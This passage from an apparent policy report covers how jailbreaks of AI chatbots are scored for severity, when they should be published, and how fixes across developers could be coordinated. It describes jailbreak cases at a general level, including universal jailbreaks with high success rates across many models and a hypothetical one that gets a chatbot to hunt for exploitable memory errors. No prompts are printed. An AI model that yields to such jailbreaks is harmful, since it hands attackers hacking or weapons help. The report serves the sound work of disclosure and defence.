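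In late November 2026, Anthropic still called the scale an early draft on its page. The company has started to use similar language elsewhere, writing in its safety document for Fable 5.1, a later version of the model, that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". No other developer or government appears to have publicly adopted the scale.

### Log4Shell before and after disclosure

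Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a jailbreak's score can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose somebody had jailbroken a capable model in December 2021 and got it to find the flaw before anyone else knew about it. The jailbreak would have been severe because no existing tool could do that, so the capability gain would have been large. If somebody jailbreaks a model today and it finds Log4Shell, the capability gain is zero because every scanner detects the flaw, and scoring stops at CJS-0.

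Log4Shell's CVSS base score is still 10 because CVSS measures what an attacker could do to a computer that still runs the faulty software, and that danger is the same as it was in 2021. CJS instead measures what the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, which is nothing when a chatbot points out a famous flaw that a free scanner would also find.

By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding would probably be a CJS-0, because weaker models matched everything in the report. That rating would be convenient for Anthropic, which drafted the scale after the shutdown. It would also depend heavily on what the grader counts as an existing tool.

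### Scoring an invented finding

Suppose a tester finds a way to make a chatbot search video players for memory errors, some of which would let an attacker take over a computer when its owner opens a file.

| Axis | Facts | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | The chatbot finds some errors that normally take an expert weeks, but two in three of its reports are false alarms | Fairly high |
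| Breadth | The technique works on many video players, but only for this type of error | Fairly low |
| Ease of weaponisation | Each program takes about 30 carefully worded attempts, and the attacker has to write the exploit | Low |
| Discoverability | The tester needed months to find the technique and has told only the developer | Zero |

The total would be modest. The attacker gains something real, but the work is slow and covers only one type of error. If one of the errors were in software on most of the world's phones, the developer could raise the severity level for that reason alone.

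If the tester gets no reply and posts the technique online, its discoverability score rises to the maximum. If another user then condenses it into a prompt that works on the first try, ease of weaponisation rises too. But if a rival company releases a chatbot a few months later that finds the same errors for anybody who asks, the capability gain falls to zero, so the jailbreak becomes a CJS-0 even though nobody has fixed it.

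### Which tools count as existing?

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools keeps a safety team from spending time on information that anyone can find with a search engine. But the baseline rises with each new model. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, each slightly better at hacking than the last. A jailbreak of any one of them gives an attacker only a little more than the previous model did, so none of the ten scores high for capability gain. Yet the tenth model gives an attacker far more than anything available before the first.

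It is also unclear whether a rival's chatbot counts as an existing tool if the attacker has to jailbreak it first. Anthropic's June outline included weaker AI models among the existing tools, and the July draft mentions scanners, public exploit frameworks and "comparable publicly deployed resources", but neither settles the question. The answer matters because some models are cheap to jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker could find a reliable jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in its weakest domain for $24.

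If a jailbroken Grok counts toward the baseline of what attackers can already do, the worst-defended model sets that baseline for everyone. A jailbreak of a much better defended model with similar abilities would then score close to zero. That score would accurately describe the attacker's options, but it would also give careful developers an excuse to relax whenever a competitor is careless. If a jailbroken Grok doesn't count, developers will treat as new some abilities that attackers can already get for the price of a meal.

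The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question that may need common practices across the industry. The forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Publicity raises the score

A technique that thousands of people can copy is more dangerous than one that only one researcher has, so publication should raise its severity score. But if developers fix the highest-scoring jailbreaks first, a finder can get a report handled sooner by posting the technique on X. A finder who only reports privately gets a lower score and may wait longer. This would also help explain why viral jailbreaks sometimes get quick fixes, even if developers don't favour famous finders.

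The draft also scores a technique zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. If the UK AI Security Institute and an unknown student each reported the same easily found technique, the student's report could count as more severe. Whether that is right depends on how likely a leak is, but a reporter's silence doesn't stop others from finding the technique. Pliny, for example, independently developed a jailbreak much like Barton-Cooper's. A better score for a confidential technique would reflect how soon someone else is likely to find it.

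### What the jailbroken model can do

Resilient Cyber calls the four axes a solid foundation but objects that they leave out what a jailbroken model has access to. The same technique is far more dangerous against an AI agent that controls a company's servers than against a customer service chatbot. The objection is fair for a business that deploys agents, but it matters less when an attacker wants ransomware, since the attacker only needs the chatbot to write the code.

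*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a scale that partly fills this gap. Its four axes are universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality and diffusion roughly match breadth and discoverability, and "unlocks" is the danger of the material the jailbreak releases. Depth, which has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft, describes whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, throughout a conversation, or during long tasks in which the model acts on its own. The distinction is useful because a jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer may fail halfway through a cyberattack that takes hundreds of steps.

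### Harms other than hacking

CJS doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons, which are the subject of some of the most worrying reports. The idea of capability gain still applies to them, but it is harder to measure because nobody can safely test a recipe for a pathogen the way a hacker can test an exploit. How much an answer helps also depends on whether the reader has the laboratory skills to use it.

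0DIN, the bug bounty programme with the catalogue of known jailbreaks, has its own scale for a wider range of harms. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 based on how many models and companies a technique affects, how many subjects it works on, and how dangerous the answers are. 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion* lists seven tests on subjects including nerve agents, anthrax, illegal drugs and the text of Harry Potter. Each test scores an answer out of 100 for how much of the prohibited content it contains, and 0DIN accepts anthrax answers for its bounty if they score 70% or more.

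0DIN's scoring method is public and easy to repeat. However, its points measure how much prohibited content an answer contains rather than how much of that content is new, so an answer assembled from old textbooks could earn nearly all of them. The scale is therefore better for comparing how well safeguards hold than for deciding which jailbreak helps an attacker most.

### Should developers grade their own products?

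The developer usually decides how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic grades reports to its biology bounty using an "internal grading rubric" that it doesn't publish. The draft CJS scale is more open, since any security expert can read the criteria and dispute a score.

Developers have good practical reasons to do the grading themselves. Measuring capability gain may require comparing the jailbroken product with the same model without safeguards, which outsiders usually can't use. The developer can also search its records to see whether anybody else has used the technique. In an emergency it has to decide within hours, and waiting for an outside panel would delay the fix. Each additional grader could also leak a working prompt. In biology, a very detailed rubric could itself be risky if it showed attackers which parts of an answer matter most.

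Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers have an incentive to understate severity, because they like to boast about how well their models withstand outside testing. They also say standards differ so much that a finding one company puts in its top category "might barely raise an eyebrow" at another. They don't cite a proven case of a company giving a false grade, which would be hard to prove while the rubrics and findings are secret. Finders have the opposite incentive, since a higher grade can bring more money and attention, so neither side is well placed to make the final judgment.

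Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert in the field to check whether a finding qualifies. A finder who disagreed with the grade could appeal to an independent expert. The company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include such cases in published statistics. (They would eventually like an independent body to grade all reports.)

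Appeals would deal with most of the practical objections. The developer could still grade a report and fix the jailbreak at once. Only disputed cases would go to an outside expert, who could work under a confidentiality agreement. The expert would sometimes need access to the model without its safeguards, but developers already give some government testers such access. Publishing a biology rubric is harder, though a company could publish the general criteria and show the sensitive details only to vetted experts.

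Resilient Cyber warns that a severity scale owned by the companies it applies to will lack credibility, and suggests moving the work to an independent organisation such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. OWASP is already developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws, AIVSS, which had reached version 0.8 when the article was written. The article's author is a founding member of AIVSS and admits to being biased. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives among the founding members, so the companies would have some influence over the scale but wouldn't control it.

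CNAS proposes that the US government judge severity. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported attack, try variants, test it on other companies' models and then grade it. The response would range from an ordinary fix to cutting off public access. This process would have been useful in June, when officials ordered restrictions on Fable 5 before anyone had published a comparison with other models. Government graders have no product to protect, and they may know more than a company does about what foreign hackers can already do. But they answer to an administration that may have its own quarrel with the developer, as the Trump administration did with Anthropic, so developers would need a way to appeal against the government's grades too.

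## Should jailbreaks be published, and who should coordinate the fixes?

Someone who finds a working jailbreak can post it at once, report it privately and publish later, or never publish it. Pliny the Liberator usually posts jailbreaks at once. In August 2025, Pliny announced a jailbreak of OpenAI's new GPT-OSS models on X instead of submitting it privately, even though OpenAI had just opened a $500,000 challenge for people who reported new risks in those models (Dataconomy, 2025).

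In July 2026, Pliny announced a technique but withheld the details, citing fear of further model bans. The month before, a US government order had led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline. Pliny's stated worry was therefore how officials would react, rather than how attackers might use the technique. There is no clear public record of what followed, including whether Pliny gave the technique to any developer. If Pliny told nobody, the decision may have protected access to the models, but it left the flaw unfixed, and someone else could find it.

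### Publishing at once

People who publish immediately can point to developers' poor responses to private reports. AIM-Nelson got two template replies from Anthropic in 94 days, while OpenAI added safeguards after disturbing fake pictures spread widely on social media. Piao and colleagues also cite a case study in which even major AI providers were slow to respond to a researcher's report. Some finders publish to force a quick fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher's recent publication of six Microsoft flaws as a warning to vendors that make legal threats or break promises.

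Publication also informs people outside the developer. A hospital choosing a chatbot, or a legislator deciding whether to regulate one, can't judge its safeguards if every failure is confidential. Many jailbreaks release nothing dangerous, such as those that only make a chatbot swear or repeat a textbook, and keeping these secret mostly protects the developer's reputation. Waiting for a fix also achieves little when the model's weights are public, as they are for GPT-OSS.

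People who find jailbreaks often can't tell whether the chatbot's answers are dangerous. Pliny's GPT-OSS post listed the nerve agent VX alongside petrol bombs, and it takes a chemist to judge whether a chatbot's instructions for VX would work. If someone misjudges the danger and publishes the prompt, they can't withdraw it once other people have copied it.

It is also doubtful that publicity produces lasting fixes. Pliny told VentureBeat during the GPT-4o period that none of Pliny's jailbreaks had ever been fully patched, and that a few retries or small changes of wording could revive them. The claim was partly a boast, and it predates companies' use of today's classifiers. But if it was true, a good deal of public embarrassment had led to only partial fixes.

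### Keeping the technique secret

Some jailbreaks may work on most models and have no quick fix, which is the best reason never to publish them. When a software company discloses a flaw, system administrators can install an update or switch off the affected feature, but chatbot users can't repair the model, so a published prompt is far more useful to attackers than to users. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit publication in their biology bounties by binding participants to secrecy indefinitely.

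Keeping a jailbreak secret gives the developer time to repair the flaw, but it is a poor substitute for a repair because other people may discover the same technique. Barton-Cooper and Pliny independently developed similar jailbreaks within months of each other. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that a criminal finds a particular technique without help. The chance that this has happened is about 14% after three months and 71% after two years.

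Strict secrecy also discourages people who find jailbreaks from reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris asking why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". They add that Anthropic itself has written about the danger that someone without a legitimate, well-paid way to report a jailbreak might sell it on a black market.

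Keeping a dangerous prompt secret doesn't require hiding the fact that the jailbreak existed. An attacker can do little with that information, but governments and customers need it.

### Why embargoes are harder than in software

For ordinary software, the usual compromise between secrecy and immediate publication is an embargo. Anthropic quotes the US government's view that, in the vast majority of cases, "responsibly disclosing a newly discovered vulnerability is clearly in ..."

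An embargo should work better for jailbreaks than for software flaws in one respect. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit by studying a security patch, and they can use it against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. A chatbot's developer changes a classifier on its own servers, which protects every user at once and shows attackers very little about the flaw.

Most other differences make an embargo harder. A single jailbreak may work on a dozen companies' models and on many products built with them. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), point out that companies often build these models into products without the public knowing, so it is hard even to list everyone who should be warned. Somebody also has to test the prompt on each model, which usually breaks the developer's terms of use.

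Companies won't all block a jailbreak at the same time. Suppose four of them need six weeks or less and a fifth needs twenty. If the finder publishes the prompt after eight weeks, attackers can use it on the fifth company's model for another twelve. If the finder waits until all five have blocked it, the slowest company determines when the jailbreak becomes public.

It is also unclear when a jailbreak counts as fixed. CSET warns that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix only part of the problem, at considerable expense or with a loss of performance. An embargo on publishing a jailbreak until it is fixed may therefore never end, so it needs an end date.

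A description of a jailbreak can be nearly as useful to an attacker as the jailbreak itself. A software company can name the affected version and tell people to update without explaining the attack. But jailbreaks are written in ordinary language, so someone with experience may be able to reconstruct one from an outline of how it disguises the request.

Barton-Cooper faced this problem when he published results for his own universal jailbreak. He tested it with 179 harmful requests on 23 models from seven companies. On the nine most vulnerable models, it succeeded between 84% and 100% of the time. He named the models and the general kinds of trick involved, since all of these were already in the research literature, but withheld the prompt and the details of how he had combined the tricks. He offered to share more with affected developers and government institutes. He still worried that his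 figures would direct attackers to the easiest targets as well as warn the public.

Releasing information in stages, as he did, seems better than a single publication date. After a fixed period, the person who found a jailbreak could reveal that it existed, which products it affected and how the companies responded. A prompt that helps people build weapons could stay confidential for much longer, perhaps permanently. If a jailbreak only produces rude poems, the finder has little reason to withhold the prompt for more than a few weeks.

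### Longpre's proposals of March 2025

Longpre and Appel summarise proposals from a paper with 34 authors, who work in fields including machine learning, law and security. One proposal is that people who find flaws use a standard AI Flaw Report, which would identify the system, describe the flaw, explain how to reproduce it and name the policies it violates. The report should also state how often the bad output appears, which a screenshot can't show.

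Longpre and Appel want developers to run disclosure programmes that accept safety problems as well as conventional security flaws. Finders could report anonymously and stay in contact while the company reproduced and fixed the problem. Longpre and Appel say the plain email address many companies offer doesn't allow this. They also want a safe harbour, in which a company promises not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke its testing rules. This promise would be firmer than Anthropic's current policy, under which the company alone decides whether a finder acted in good faith.

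They also propose an AI Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to the developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies concerned, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of the embargo and deal with companies that asked for more time.

### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI puts the standard report into practice as a web form (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Its eight-step process starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual images of children.

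The student with the virus jailbreak that works on five companies' chatbots would answer no, yes and no on the form, then see questions about flaws an attacker could exploit. Someone whose chatbot had already given harmful medical advice would see different questions.

The form has up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory. Developers told the team that a model's name is often not enough to investigate a report. Claude, for example, comes in many versions and modes, and people reach it through Anthropic's website, its developer interface and other companies' products. Once the student has identified the affected products, the form shows the relevant company policies and suggests who should receive the report. The student can choose among these recipients or download the report and send it to them directly. The report uses JSON-LD, a format that software can read and load into the recipient's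 tracking system.

FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy of the reports, which avoids creating a database of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal. But without a record of each case, the software can't remind a company that hasn't replied, enforce a publication date or measure how long fixes take, so these jobs need an organisation with staff.

When Zhu and colleagues released the demonstration version of FLARE-AI on July 1, 2026, it could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other organisations, it produced a list of recipients and a file to download, so the student might still have had to contact all five companies. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that FLARE-AI sends reports directly into CERT/CC's coordination process, a stronger claim than its makers made at launch. CERT/CC helped develop the system, and OpenAI, Anthropic and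 Google advised on it, but their involvement doesn't oblige any company to act on a report.

There is also little evidence yet that the form works better than existing channels. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, and the team then clarified confusing terms and added missing "unknown" options. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research the question of whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up triage.

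The automatic suggestions could be risky for a serious jailbreak because the form preselects incident databases as well as developers, and some of these databases exist to make AI failures public. Publicity is sensible for a report about biased answers, but not for a prompt that gets a chatbot to help with biological weapons. The student would do better to leave the prompt out of the report and let the affected developers ask for it.

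### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want several changes that companies could make immediately. Non-disclosure agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but people who find jailbreaks could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They could also warn governments and other affected companies. Reporting channels would stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm, instead of opening for a month or two to test one product. Each company would also publish the rubric it uses to grade severity.

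For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would take the student's report, check their identity and grade the jailbreak with help from outside specialists. It would then notify all five companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the student publish with credit and pay them a bounty funded by the companies. It would also publish the statistics on jailbreaks and fix times that outsiders now lack.

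The clearinghouse could also host shared data for training safety classifiers. This might be its most useful job, because Peng and colleagues found that a developer could block most of a class of jailbreaks after seeing one example. An example from one company could then help protect the others before anyone tried the same attack on their models.

CERT/CC already does part of this work, as it did for Kuszmar's Time Bandit jailbreak. But it doesn't pay bounties, and judging the student's report would take a biologist.

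The two proposals differ on anonymity. Longpre and Appel want to let finders report anonymously, which would help those who fear a ban for breaking a company's terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want identity checks for everyone who submits a jailbreak, partly because the clearinghouse would also manage confidentiality agreements. A reasonable compromise would be to accept anonymous reports but require a name before paying a bounty or sharing confidential material.

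### Official measures

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. It would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute patches, with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure taking part voluntarily. The order doesn't mention jailbreaks, and its clearinghouse is different from what Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose under a similar name.

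The law firm K&L Gates (2026) reports that the White House launched the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. According to CyberScoop, the White House said it was already receiving information about flaws and prioritising patches. If someone jailbroke a chatbot and used it to find a flaw in a web browser, Gold Eagle could coordinate the browser's repair, but the order does not make it responsible for repairing the chatbot's safeguards.

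The order also instructs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It includes no safe harbour for researchers who test AI systems.

Anthropic's separate promise to warn the government about significant jailbreaks is more relevant. It also said it would take part in the clearinghouse and share the new safeguards it builds in response to jailbreaks so that officials can test them. But these promises bind only Anthropic, which would normally decide which jailbreaks are significant.

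The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its member companies, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe as a way to exchange jailbreak data and defences. They want the forum to publish how much the companies use it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports of flaws to their competitors. The companies may share more than outsiders can see, but someone who reports a flaw to one member can't check whether the report reached the others.

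In early December 2026, the White House said that six AI companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. An auditor could check whether a company reads and answers the jailbreak reports it receives, if the terms of the audit include that. The agreement doesn't by itself give people who find jailbreaks a new place to report them.

Reporting laws mostly concern harm that has already happened. Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which requires incident reports for high-risk AI systems, a legal category that doesn't automatically include every chatbot. They define an incident as a real event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation, whereas a flaw may not have harmed anyone yet. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents, which it also defines mainly by actual harm. A chemical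 weapons jailbreak found in private may therefore be a serious danger that neither law requires anyone to report.

British agencies have addressed jailbreaks more directly, though only through advice. In September 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) broadly welcomed public programmes for finding and fixing jailbreaks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* considers how far methods from software security can help. The agencies' suggested principles cover both paid bounties and unpaid disclosure programmes. According to Professional Security, they also warned that companies without the right preparation might mishandle the reports.

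| Measure | Form | Covers jailbreaks? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold Eagle | Voluntary US clearinghouse | Not in the order that created it |
| Anthropic's promise to the US government | One company's commitment | Yes, if significant |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Sharing among member companies | Yes, but the extent of use isn't public |
| Outside auditors | Agreement with six companies | Depends on the terms of each audit |
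| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Law for high-risk systems | Only as part of a reportable incident |
| California's SB 53 | State law for the largest models | Mainly after actual harm |
| NCSC and AISI principles | Advice | Yes |

### The costs of coordination

A form that makes reporting easier also makes it easier to send bad reports. Suppose people submit 1,000 reports a month, of which 20 are serious, and send every one to 12 companies. If each report takes an hour to assess, the companies spend 12,000 hours in total. If a clearinghouse assessed the reports first and forwarded only the 20 serious ones, it would spend 1,000 hours and the companies would spend 240, for a total of 1,240. But an overworked clearinghouse could delay an urgent report to all 12 companies.

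Small developers would find it harder to take part. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that machine-readable reports may favour large companies, which can afford to connect the reports to their own systems.

Sharing reports widely also increases the risk of leaks. If each of 12 recipients has a 2% chance of leaking a prompt during an embargo, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 22%. A clearinghouse that stored every unfixed jailbreak would also be an attractive target. It could reduce the risk by storing only a description and asking the finder to send the prompt directly to each affected developer. This would slow grading, because the specialists would also have to request the prompt to reproduce the jailbreak.

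Funding is a harder problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the participating developers to pay for the bounties, but then the clearinghouse would depend on money from companies whose failures it publishes. Fixed contributions for several years would make it harder for a company to stop paying after an unfavourable report. A company that refused to contribute might still get free warnings, since the clearinghouse would want it to fix dangerous flaws. Government funding would avoid both problems, but it could draw the clearinghouse into disputes like the one between Anthropic and the Trump administration.

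Developers could also ignore the arrangement. When CERT/CC coordinated the Inception jailbreak in 2025, it listed seven vendors but included a statement from only one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave admit that FLARE-AI depends on companies choosing to engage. A clearinghouse would have somewhat more leverage, because it could publish, without revealing the prompt, that a company had left a serious jailbreak unfixed for four months.

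Barton-Cooper and Gleave think a clearinghouse could eventually give regulators a basis for mandatory deadlines, and Anthropic has called for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. A legal deadline for a complete fix would be unrealistic because many fixes are partial, and it might push companies to release classifiers that block too many harmless requests. An easier rule would require every developer to have a person answer serious reports within a few days and to tell the finder, by a fixed date, what it has changed.
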